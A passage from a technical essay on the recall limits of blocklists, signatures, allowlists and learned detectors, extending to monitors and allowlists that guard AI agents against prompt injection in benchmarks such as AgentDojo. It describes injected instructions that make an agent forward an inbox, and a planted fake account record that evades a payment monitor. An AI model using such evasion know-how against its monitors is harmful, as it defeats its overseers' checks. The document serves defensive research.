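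From January to March 2018 the telescope recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses. The nine lists of scanners together held 425,286 addresses in those months, and 363,799 of these appeared in the telescope's data. The lists therefore covered about 1.8% of the scanners.

This low coverage seems to come mostly from the length of the lists rather than poor selection. If every scanner counts once, 425,286 entries can cover at most 2.1% of 20.7 million scanners. The lists reached about 86% of that maximum, so choosing better addresses could have added only 0.3 percentage points. Covering half the scanners would have taken more than 10 million single-address entries, or entries that each block a whole range.

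However, the lists covered around 10% of the most active scanners, those that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. The lists therefore probably covered a larger share of scanning traffic than of scanning computers, but Li and colleagues did not calculate the share of traffic.

For spam they had no comparable count of senders, so they measured how far the five spam lists overlapped.

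| Spam list | Addresses over the whole period | Average at any one time | Share on no other spam list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid IP Reputation | 543,583 | 6,551 | 99.9% |
| Badips Postfix | 328,258 | 27,951 | 90.5% |
| Badips Spam | 302,105 | 30,197 | 89.3% |
| Botscout | 14,514 | 4,390 | 89.3% |
| AlienVault IP Reputation | 11,292 | 1,328 | 96.6% |

The averages for the two Badips lists depend on the researchers' assumption that an entry stays valid for 30 days. In the bound, n is the number of entries in force at one time. By this measure, the longest list in the table is one of the shorter ones, because it held only 6,551 addresses on average.

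When the provider added them to the list, 78.7% of its entries could not have matched anything. The internet had had no working route to those addresses at any time in the preceding week, so a computer there could not have completed a connection to a mail server. Li and colleagues think the provider may have included them on purpose, since some spam lists name address ranges that criminals control whether or not the ranges are in use.

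Content delivery networks store copies of many websites on shared machines, so blocking one of their addresses also blocks any harmless sites that use it. A malware list from the same paid service added 3,489 of these networks' addresses during the study, 1.6% of its new entries. It also contained an address of the file-storage site Dropbox.

### What little overlap implies

If two lists were independent random samples of the same attackers, we could estimate each list's coverage from their overlap. For example, if list B contained 13% of the entries on list A, it should also contain about 13% of all the attackers, because A is a random sample of them. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch are already marked.

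Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the lists of two leading commercial vendors. Top providers in this market charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. In a five-month sample from 2018, the two lists shared 44 entries, which were 13% of the first vendor's entries and 1.3% of the second's. If the vendors found their entries independently of each other, the first covered 1.3% of the attackers' resources and the second 13%, so a customer who bought both lists would have had about 14%.

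However, the two vendors' lists are probably not independent, because each vendor sees mainly what happens on its own customers' networks. If the vendors have different customers, both may cover their own customers' attackers well and still overlap very little, which would make coverage look worse than it is. Copying between vendors would increase the overlap and make coverage look better than it is.

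Bouwman and colleagues also compared the entries that the two vendors published from 2013 to 2018 about 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes appeared on both lists. The highest overlap was 21%, for the addresses of one group. Whatever their true coverage, each vendor missed most of what the other found about the same attackers. When both listed an entry, the second vendor listed it on average more than a month after the first.

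Four free lists published 187,996 addresses in October 2018, including only 3 of the first vendor's entries and 10 of the second's.

The researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who worked with paid lists. They were surprisingly unconcerned about limited coverage and preferred short, carefully selected lists because analysts wasted less time on false alarms. One head of a security team said that a paid source had "negative value" because its false alarms wasted analysts' time. Few measured coverage or the time lost to false alarms, and most judged a list by their analysts' impressions.

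The measurements in both studies end in 2018. Jin, Kim and colleagues also note in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few empirical studies have examined how well shared threat data reduces attacks.

### From domains to banks

It costs spammers very little to change the address that sends a message or the website it advertises. But to sell anything, they also need a bank that accepts card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam to these banks.

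Researchers collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the advertised sites. They concentrated on medicines, replica luxury goods and software, which 45 businesses sold through 69,002 domains. Most of these businesses were affiliate programs, which run the online shop and pay spammers a commission on each sale. The researchers then tried to place 120 orders and recorded the seller's bank for the 76 that were authorised, finding 13 banks in all.

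The paper gives each program's share of the spam and the banks that handled its test orders, so adding the shares gives $C_n$ for banks. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan served programs with about 63% of the spam. A bank in St Kitts and Nevis adds 17 points, and DnB Nord in Latvia adds 15. These sums count all of World Pharmacy's spam under Azerigazbank, although that program also used a Canadian bank. They also assume that the brands of ZedCash, a large program, used the St Kitts bank unless a test order went to another bank.

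The paper does not give each domain's share of the spam, but it gives the number of domains per program, which is enough to calculate a minimum share for the busiest domains. PH Online, for example, had 0.96% of the spam and 101 domains, an average of 0.0095% each. Its three busiest domains must have had at least three times that, or about 0.03%. The same calculation gives the minimum for 1,000 domains, starting with the programs that had the most spam per domain.

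| What each entry names | Entries | Largest share of the spam they can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised domain | 3 | at least 0.03% |
| Advertised domain | 1,000 | at least 6% |
| Address of a web server | 100 | over 80% |
| Company that registers domains | 1 | almost 40% |
| Seller's bank | 1 | 63% |
| Seller's bank | 2 | 80% |
| Seller's bank | 3 | 95% |

Some domains certainly carried more spam than the average for their program, so the true figures are higher than these minimums. But even at a hundred times the minimum, three domains would cover only 3%, compared with 95% for three banks. As with the files sorted by hash, family and goal, the ceiling depends on how the analyst sorts the same attacks.

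A spam filter cannot use a list of banks, since an email does not name the seller's bank. Levchenko and colleagues propose that the banks that issue cards to Western customers use the list instead and refuse certain payments to the banks on it. The spam would still arrive, but the sale would fail. Refusing every payment to Azerigazbank would also block sales by honest merchants that bank there, so the proposal covers only purchases from selected kinds of merchant made without the physical card. This is feasible because card payments carry a code for the type of business. Most of the spammers' shops used the correct code, though ZedCash used a general one for direct marketing.

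The main argument for acting against banks is that they are hard for spammers to replace. Many domains cost less than a dollar each when bought in bulk. Opening a new merchant account took at least five days even through intermediaries, and could take weeks directly with a bank.

But the sellers switched banks in the following months. Around 25 January 2011, RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, which together had 59% of the spam, apparently moved from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. EvaPharmacy, with another 9%, moved from DnB Nord to B&N Bank in Russia. If the programs' shares of the spam stayed the same and no other large program moved, the coverage of a fixed list of the original three banks would have fallen from 95% to about 28%. Payments remained almost as concentrated as before, so a new list of the three busiest banks, with Bank Standard and B&N Bank replacing Azerigazbank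 and DnB Nord, would have covered about 86%.

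## Broad rules and attacks that trip several rules

Refusing payments to one bank can stop sales from thousands of spammed domains. If each domain counts as a pattern, the rule blocking that bank is broad, meaning it matches many patterns at once. The bound of $C_n$ does not hold for such rules, but a looser version does.

Write $A_j$ for the set of attacks that rule j flags. Recall is the probability that a random attack falls in at least one of these sets, which is the probability of their union:

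$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) = P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n)$$

This equation needs no premise about patterns. It puts recall somewhere between the recall of the best single rule and the sum of the recalls of all n rules. To get a ceiling from the attack distribution, the analyst must also know how broad the rules are. If each attack shows one pattern and each rule matches at most b patterns, then n rules match at most nb patterns, so

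$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) \le C_{nb}(\mathcal{D})$$

The table gives this ceiling for eight rules.

| Most patterns per rule (b) | 1,000 equally common patterns | A million patterns, shares proportional to 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 4% | 30% |
| 50 | 40% | 46% |
| 125 | 100% | 52% |

Eight rules that each match 50 patterns can catch at most 400 patterns, the same maximum as 400 rules that each match one. But a rule can match 50 patterns only if they share a feature it can detect, and it is useful only if few harmless events share that feature.

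If an attack can contain several patterns, the ceiling becomes the sum of the $nb$ largest values of $q_i$, the share of attacks that contain pattern $i$.

### Choosing rules that overlap

If each rule catches a single pattern, the best list of n rules covers the n most common patterns. Broad rules can overlap, so the operator has to count how many attacks each rule would add to those the others already catch. Computer scientists call choosing the best list of such rules the maximum coverage problem. Trying every combination is impractical for long lists of candidates, since there are about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose eight rules from 1,000.

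The greedy method is much faster. It first picks the rule that catches the most attacks, then repeatedly adds the rule that catches the most of what remains. In the example of 100 attacks, suppose the operator can run two of three candidate rules. One matches patterns A and C (50 attacks), another A and D (45), and the third B and C (30). The greedy method picks the rule for A and C, then the rule for B and C, which adds only the 20 attacks of pattern B, for a total of 70. The best pair is the rule for A and D with the rule for B and C, which together catch 75.

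The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Suppose the best list of n rules catches K attacks. However many attacks the greedy list has caught so far, adding the whole of the best list would bring the total to at least K. At least one rule on the best list must therefore close 1/n or more of the gap, and the greedy method picks a rule that adds at least as many attacks. Each pick leaves at most $1 - 1/n$ of the gap, so after n picks

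$$\text{attacks caught} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n\right) K \;>\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) K \;\approx\; 0.63\,K$$

For eight rules the guarantee is 65.6% of the best possible total.

It assumes that the only limit is the number of rules. Operators also limit false positives, and adjusting for this by picking the rule with the most catches per false alarm can fail badly. Suppose the false-positive limit is 5%, one rule catches 60 attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and another catches one attack at 0.05%. The second rule has the better ratio, so it is picked first. If the two rules flag different harmless events, adding the first would then exceed the limit, and the operator catches one attack instead of 60.

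### Rules that describe a vulnerability

Attackers can vary an exploit endlessly, but every version has to trigger the same flaw. In *Shield*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) proposed writing one filter for each vulnerability to detect attempts to trigger it. The Slammer worm, for example, attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 by sending more data than the program had set aside memory for. The filter for that vulnerability drops any UDP packet that arrives at port 1434 and exceeds the legal size. It does not check the rest of the packet, so disguising the worm's code does not help the attacker.

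If each exploit counts as a pattern, such a filter is also exempt from the 1 − U ceiling on rules derived from past attacks, because someone who knows the vulnerability can write the filter before anyone has exploited it.

Wang and colleagues checked how widely the idea applied by reviewing all 49 security bulletins that Microsoft published in 2003. Twelve described flaws that a worm might exploit without any user action, and all twelve were suitable for a filter. Another 24 required the user to do something, such as visit a malicious website. These were usually hard to filter because a malicious file can arrive by many routes, and the filter might have to run a web page's script to recognise the attack. The filter for Slammer raised no false alarms on 36 test requests, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove it never would.

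Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, gave the idea an exact definition. Take a program P and a condition c that marks unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The vulnerability corresponds to a set of inputs:

$$L_{P,c} = \{x : \text{running } P \text{ on input } x \text{ meets condition } c\}$$

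A perfect signature flags every input in this set and nothing else. A signature that simulates the whole program would do that, but it might never finish running. Simpler signatures, such as regular expressions, cannot in general avoid misses and false alarms at the same time, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Brumley and colleagues chose to tolerate misses rather than false alarms.

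Their software produced signatures automatically from a single sample exploit. For a vulnerability in the web server ATPhttpd, it took a little over a second to produce a regular expression that matches more than $10^{1900}$ different requests. The paper says this expression will catch every variant of the exploit, but according to the paper's own conditions, an attack can use the command HEAD as well as GET and only needs a file name longer than 677 characters. The expression requires GET and a name of at least 816 characters, with slashes in fixed places, so it misses an attack with a 700-character file name.

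The gap arose because the software analysed only the route that the sample exploit took through the program. It could combine all the routes in a 15-line example, but the functions in the real servers were too large for it to do the same. Breadth is therefore a poor guide to recall. If each distinct request counts as a pattern, b is so large that the ceiling is useless, yet the rule still misses simple variants.

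False alarms were less of a problem. Brumley and colleagues generated a signature for BIND, a program that answers domain-name lookups, and it flagged none of a million recorded requests.

### Five broad rules for AI agents

The five rules that flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo are also very broad. Each covers one class of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A rule fires if the agent takes an action in its class without earlier approval. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to classes by searching the tools' names for words such as "delete" or "send_email".

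If each set of tools counts as a pattern, roughly as in Zhang's clustering, even a rule that matches any use of one tool covers about half of all possible patterns. An agent with ten tools can use 1,023 different sets of them, and 512 of those include any given tool. Such a rule also matches regardless of the order or timing of calls, whereas Zhang's invariants require two particular calls within five steps.

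The approval condition made no difference in AgentDojo because the user sends one message at the start of each run and never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same results. They also ran the rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks made of calls that look harmless individually. The rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 attacks (71.8%). The other 136 ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a calendar change. On R-Judge, where the harm often lies in what the agent writes, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

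The paper does not break down the range of 48.4% to 91.7% by model, so readers can't compare its results with Zhang's for each model. The range also covers only successful attacks, whereas Zhang's recall covers all attacks. The five rules fired on 34.3% of the 6,680 attacks on GPT-4o, successful or not.

The rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless GPT-4o runs. Results varied greatly between the four groups of tasks.

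| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The 97.4% for banking is weak evidence that the rules can distinguish attacks from normal activity. Legitimate banking tasks often involve payments too, and the five rules together fired on about four in five harmless runs, so they would probably have fired on most of the attacked runs even without an attack.

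The rule for settings and devices flagged 16.2% of successful attacks and the rule for deletions flagged 15.9%, but the settings rule overlaps more with other rules. Only 38 attacks set off the settings rule alone, compared with 259 for the deletion rule, so dropping the settings rule would lower recall from 70.1% to just 68.2%.

To reduce false alarms in banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule for moving money with a narrower one. It flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient in an account record:

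$$\text{transfer to } p \;\wedge\; \neg\,(\text{an earlier account record names } p)$$

| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer or payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Only to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The new rule is narrower in one sense, but it still covers every attacker's account without naming any. False alarms fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but there were only 25 such runs, so the difference is 5 runs. Results from other models support the drop, since false alarms fell for 20 of 22 models and stayed the same for the other two. They could not have risen, because the new rule fires only where the old one would, but they could have stayed the same for more models.

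An attacker can defeat a simple version of the payee rule by planting one line that looks like an account record. This worked in 94% of the attacks the rule had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust only records returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, which stopped the trick without lowering recall or raising false alarms. They note that an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the new rule.

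All these figures come from recordings, so they do not show how an agent would behave after a monitor blocked one of its calls. Recall also depends on how the researchers sort tools into classes. Correcting errors in the keyword matching raised recall from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three alternative sortings gave recall between 69.0% and 79.9%, with false-positive rates from 26.0% to 43.9%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules are suitable for picking out runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

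### When attacks are rare

Even reviewing the flagged runs would be a heavy burden if attacks were rare. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, then in a million runs the five rules would flag about 700 of the 1,000 attacks and about 292,000 of the 999,000 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. A test on 123 harmless runs could not confirm such a low rate, because even if the rules had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

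Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks. He imagined a small site that in a day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects ten records, so only 20 of the million are hostile.

| Hostile records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Alarms that are real |
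|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Losing almost a third of the recall hardly changes the last column, but a higher false-positive rate makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson assumed the numbers of records and intrusions, and he stressed that researchers still needed to measure them. He also warned that making a signature more general, to catch more variations of an attack, increases the risk of false alarms.

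Measurements from a company that monitors other organisations' networks partly support that warning. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, analysed about 30 million alerts and 42 confirmed incidents at two of its customers. They identified six principles for writing rules:

- Test for the malicious act itself, not for something that merely tends to accompany it.
- Raise an alert only if the attack succeeded.
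- Limit repeated alerts about the same event.
- Make exceptions for known harmless software.
- Test for the part of an attack that stays the same between variants.
- Allow that part to appear anywhere in the message.

The last two make rules broader. For example, one rule looked for "/login.cgi?cli=" in web requests, so an attacker could evade it by putting another parameter before "cli". Searching for "/login.cgi?" and "cli=" separately catches those requests too.

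The researchers compared 182 rules in six groups, each aimed at a similar kind of attack. In three groups, rules that tested for a more general feature raised significantly more unnecessary alerts, about 0.8 to 1.9 more per rule per day. The evidence is weak in two of these groups. One had only two such rules, and in the other every such rule also relied on an indirect sign of an attack, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Letting the text appear anywhere had no significant effect in any group.

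A rule can be broad without being noisy. One rule, last updated in 2014, detects the random-looking domain names that the Zeus malware generates and raises an alert only after several failed lookups. It caused hardly any unnecessary work, and during the study it caught an infection by different malware that used similar names.

An analyst at the company then rewrote some of its noisiest rules to follow the principles. Over 27 days, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a drop of 98%. On a public set of recorded attacks, they still detected every type of successful attack that the originals had detected, though by design they ignored a failed attempt to guess passwords. The evidence on detection is weaker than the evidence on alert volume, because the recordings contained only a few types of attack. Part of the drop in alerts comes from suppressing repeats, which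 doesn't change which attacks a rule matches.

### Attacks with several steps

An intruder may have to find a weak machine, break in, install software, contact it from outside and copy data out. The defender needs to notice only one of these steps. If each of five steps has a 27% chance of setting off a rule, independently of the others, the chance of catching the attack is

$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^5 \approx 79\%$$

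Steps are seldom independent, because the same attacker carries out all of them. Suppose half of attackers use well-known tools and have a 54% chance of setting off a rule at each step, while the other half use tools that no rule matches. The average for each step is still 27%, but the rules now catch 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. In the extreme case, the same 27% of attacks set off a rule at every step, so the rules catch no additional attacks after the first step.

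The attacks in STAC show another reason a five-step attack may not give the defender five chances to detect it. Their early steps are ordinary calls, so at least one of the five rules fired before the last step in only 57 of the 483 attacks.

Dependence between rules can also help the defender. In the GPT-4o runs, four of the five rules fired on 15.9%, 26.8%, 27.9% and 16.2% of successful attacks, and the rule for switching off protections never fired. Together the four caught 70.1%, more than the 63% expected if they had fired independently, probably because an attack that aims to move money seldom needs to delete files as well. Rules aimed at different goals tend to catch different attacks, but rules for successive steps of the same attack may all miss the same skilled attacker.

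Harmless activity with more steps also has more chances to set off a rule. Suppose a harmless session also has five events, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one session in 1,000 is an attack. An operator could then wait for two alarms in a session before investigating.

| Alarms needed | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Flagged sessions that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
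| 1 | 79% | 4.9% | 1 in 63 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.1% | 1 in 3.4 |

Flagging a session only after a second rule fires halves recall but makes each flagged session far more likely to be an attack. As with spam scores, the gain is smaller if one unusual but legitimate task tends to set off several rules.

The second alarm may also come too late. In 52.4% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, one of the five rules fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% the first alarm came at that call. When the first alarm came earlier, the median lead was one tool call. A monitor that pauses the agent at the first alarm could use that lead, but a person reading alerts while the agent keeps working probably could not.

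## Allowlists and learned detectors

The rules discussed so far describe attacks, while the entries in an allowlist describe permitted activity. The counting argument applies to allowlists too, but it limits how much legitimate activity they let through instead of limiting recall.

### Thirty programs against 75,000 viruses

Marcus Ranum, an early firewall designer, argued for allowlists in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). One of the six is "enumerating badness", listing everything known to be harmful. A typical antivirus package at the time listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it was far easier to list the 30 and block everything else.

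He had used the same approach for a bank's website. Any request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses went to a locked-down server that returned only images and error pages. He says the site held up well, but he gives no figures for attacks stopped or customers turned away.

He compared the world's viruses with one man's programs. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog objected, without citing figures, that the world's legitimate programs outnumber its malicious ones by orders of magnitude. In Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, Carey Nachenberg of Symantec said that legitimate software came from hundreds of thousands of vendors, so the average company could hardly keep a complete list. Symantec sold antivirus software, but Nachenberg's point about scale is reasonable.

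Other critics accepted the principle but doubted that people could apply it. *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*, a reply on Daniel Miessler's website, said that administrators maintain systems they did not write and can barely get patches installed. In *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011), Schneier argued that a fixed set of programs suited only constrained settings, such as computers in hotel lobbies. He also argued that a blocklist needed no extra staff. He still expected allowlists to spread, because iPhone buyers seemed content to let Apple approve their software.

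Ranum had anticipated the complaint that company networks are too complicated for allowlists, and asked how anyone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the company's technology was doing. NIST takes a middle position, considering allowlists especially suitable for organisations with strict central control of their computers. It advises them to run the list in monitoring mode first, to find any needed programs it leaves out.

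### The bound turned round

Sort harmless events into patterns, write $g_1 \ge g_2 \ge \dots$ for their shares, and let $G_n$ be the sum of the first n. If each entry permits one pattern, n entries let through at most $G_n$ of harmless activity, so

$$F \ge 1 - G_n$$

The proof is the earlier one with harmless events in place of attacks.

Suppose the staff of an office launch harmless programs 1,000 times in a day. The browser accounts for 400 of these launches, the email program for 250, the word processor for 150, the spreadsheet for 100 and the accounting program for 50. The other 50 launches are each of a different program. The office also faces 100 attacks. Of these, 65 start a program of the attacker's own and 10 run inside the browser as extensions. The other 25 are macros, which are small programs inside documents, and 20 of them run in the word processor and 5 in the spreadsheet.

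| Entries, most common program first | Harmless launches let through | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 90 |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 70 |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 65 |
| 55 | 100% | 0% | 65 |

Adding an entry to an allowlist can lower recall but never raise it, the reverse of a blocklist. The variety of the attackers' own programs doesn't matter, so the list blocks all 65 whether they belong to one malware family or to 65.

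The other 35 attacks get through because they use only allowed actions. Staff are allowed to open the word processor, and the macro runs inside it. Virus Bulletin's *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) makes the general objection that a file one program treats as data can be code to another, so a list of executable files misses macros unless its maker thinks of them. An entry that permits the word processor only with macros switched off would block 20 more attacks, but also every harmless macro.

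The objection about changing needs concerns missing mass, this time among harmless events. Since 50 of the 1,000 launches were of programs launched only once, the Good-Turing estimate is that 5% of the next day's launches will be of programs not among the 55. Even a list that covered every program launched the day before would therefore cause about 50 interruptions a day. If Ranum used the same 30 programs year after year, his missing mass was close to zero. He and his critics may have had different distributions of harmless events in mind.

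An allowlist is more likely to block tasks with more steps. If each action has a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, only about 60% of ten-step tasks can finish.

### Zhang's remark about allowlists

Zhang includes "behavioral allowlists" among the methods that the bound covers, but the bound does not cap their recall, because blocking by default amounts to a single rule that matches every pattern not on the list.

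For an allowlist, $C_n$ in fact gives a minimum recall. Suppose each entry permits exactly one attack pattern. An attack then gets through only if its pattern is on the list, so at most $C_n$ of attacks get through and

$$R \ge 1 - C_n(\mathcal{D})$$

This guarantee is stronger when attacks are scattered across many patterns, although a short blocklist then catches fewer of them. If each unclustered attack counts as its own pattern, any eight patterns cover at most 41% of the 135 Gemini attacks. An allowlist that permitted any eight of those patterns would therefore still block at least 59% of the attacks.

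The guarantee holds only if each allowlist entry permits one whole pattern, such as one exact set of tools. Allowlists for agents usually permit tools individually, and eight permitted tools can form 255 different sets. Recall then depends on how much harm an attacker can do with those eight tools.

### Allowlists for AI agents

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that restricts both the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may pass to them. A language model writes a list of permitted calls based on the user's request, and an ordinary program blocks any call the list doesn't permit. In the paper's example, the user wants a summary of recent emails posted to his own Slack account, but one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The list permits Slack messages to the user but not outgoing email, so the program blocks the attack and the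 summary is still sent.

The agent often learns which tool calls it needs only as it works, so the language model can propose changes to the allowlist after each tool result. A change takes effect immediately unless a solver finds that the new list would permit a call that the old one did not. In that case somebody has to approve it, which was necessary for only 6% of the changes in AgentDojo.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test suite for agents, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, completed about as many harmless tasks with Progent as without it. These results are more impressive because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools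 the task needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks that aim to corrupt the agent's written answer.

*NOMOS* (2026) found a larger drop in completion of harmless tasks. It describes a gate that checks each tool call against rules compiled from a written policy. None of 288 attacks succeeded against the gate, but the agent completed 70.8% of harmless tasks instead of 79.2%. A cruder allowlist, which removes whole tools before the agent starts, let 11.8% of attacks succeed and cut completion to 58.3%. Each defence had only 48 harmless runs, so the gap between the two is six runs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the same kind of tool filter did not reduce completion, which was 69.7% with the filter and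 67.1% without it. The effect of an allowlist on completion evidently varies a lot with the tasks and the agent.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an allowlist of known payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the list, both models completed 80% of harmless tasks, down from 100%. No attack succeeded with or without the list, so the test could not show whether it prevents attacks. Such a list always blocks the first payment to a new payee.

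### Why learned detectors escape the bound

Developers of a learned detector fit its test to examples, as Graham did with his word counts, rather than writing it by hand. Zhang says the bound does not apply to probabilistic monitors, such as neural classifiers, because they can "capture distributional spread".

The exemption is right for most such detectors because each one covers many patterns. Suppose a detector checks ten yes-or-no features of an agent's run, such as whether the payee is new, and flags any run with at least six of them. It flags 386 of the 1,024 possible combinations of features. Even if its training attacks included only 40 of those 386, it also flags the other 346. One threshold therefore covers hundreds of patterns, including some that nobody has seen, so neither $C_n$ nor the ceiling of 1 − U on rules derived from past attacks limits the detector's recall.

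Using probabilities does not by itself exempt a detector from the ceiling of 1 − U. Once trained, Graham's filter is as fixed as any signature. A neural network that flagged only exact copies of its training attacks would be subject to the same ceiling.

### The limit set by overlap

Detectors of every kind face another limit, which depends on how much attacks resemble harmless events. Let P(x) be the probability that an attack looks like x to the detector, and Q(x) the same probability for a harmless event. The **total variation distance** between them is

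$$d = \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big)$$

It is 0 if attacks and harmless events look the same to the detector, and 1 if they never look alike. If the detector flags every event in some set A, then

$$R - F = \sum_{x \in A} \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big) \le d$$

because d already includes every positive term and none of the negative ones. Hence

$$R \le F + d$$

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a distance of 0.6, recall is at most 61%. This limit holds for a list of a million rules, an allowlist or a neural network. Giving the detector more information about each event can raise the limit, but more rules or training cannot.

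Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, tested the effect of knowing an instruction's source on 123 pairs of tool calls. Within each pair, the call and the instruction behind it were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of a tool, where an attacker might have planted it. A detector that sees only the call has d = 0 and can do no better than guess. When also given the source, a language model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored only 56.1%, so a detector may also fail to use the information it has.

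### The best possible trade-off

Detectors often cannot reach the limit of F + d at low false-positive rates. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the exact maximum. The best detector ranks events by the ratio P(x)/Q(x) and flags from the top until it reaches its allowed number of false positives. Any other choice uses some of that allowance on events that yield fewer attacks per false alarm.

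Suppose the detector can distinguish only three kinds of event.

| Appearance | Share of attacks | Share of harmless events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |
| Unusual | 40% | 9.5% | 4.2 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |

The distance d is 0.295 + 0.305 = 0.6. With 1% false positives allowed, the detector flags every suspicious event, which uses 0.5 percentage points of the allowance. It uses the other 0.5 points to flag one in 19 unusual events, chosen at random.

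| False-positive rate | Limit from F + d | Best possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 61% | 32% |
| 5% | 65% | 49% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% |

The right-hand column traces the Neyman–Pearson frontier. Ray applies it to monitors for AI agents and notes that no combination of detectors using the same information can beat it. Richer information can improve the frontier for the defender but cannot worsen it.

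Real detectors may fall well short of it. Ray had 23 language models score 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. When Ray set Gemma-2-9B's threshold to miss at most 10% of the attackers' goals, it missed only 1% but flagged 78% of the users' tasks. When Ray set the thresholds to miss at most 5%, every model blocked everything.

The frontier is also calculated on the assumption that blocking a call does not change what happens next. An agent may try something else after a block, and in Ray's live reruns a few attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place. Overall, the stricter gate, which blocked 78% of calls, still reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs.

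### Tests on unseen cases

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measures how well a learned monitor catches problems absent from its training, though the problems were failures rather than attacks. AI agents wrote programs to play video games, manage a simulated online service and compile reports. The researchers then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. The monitor had learned the usual range of various measurements from 20 normal runs of each program, so it was in effect a learned allowlist. The table compares it with the checks the agents had written into their own programs.

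| Task | Failures | Missed by learned monitor | Missed by written checks | Learned monitor's alarms when the program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 168 | 5% | 52% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 22 | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 0% | 64% | 52% |
| AppWorld (reports) | 28 | 61% | 89% | 40% |
| Craftax (game) | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In most tasks the learned monitor caught far more failures than the written checks, although its training included no failures. The last column gives the share of changed environments in which the monitor raised an alarm but the program still worked. These false alarms occur because the monitor detects departures from normal, many of which are harmless. In AppWorld it missed most failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record, so many failed runs looked normal.

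Shi and colleagues tested three learned detectors of injected instructions on AgentDojo and found high rates of misses and false alarms. They attribute these errors to differences between AgentDojo and the detectors' training data. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that another learned detector, PIGuard, stopped every attack in a fixed set against an agent that ran on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but 8.2% of newly generated attacks succeeded. The agent completed 54.4% of harmless tasks with PIGuard and 89.5% without it.

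## When rules are updated and attackers respond

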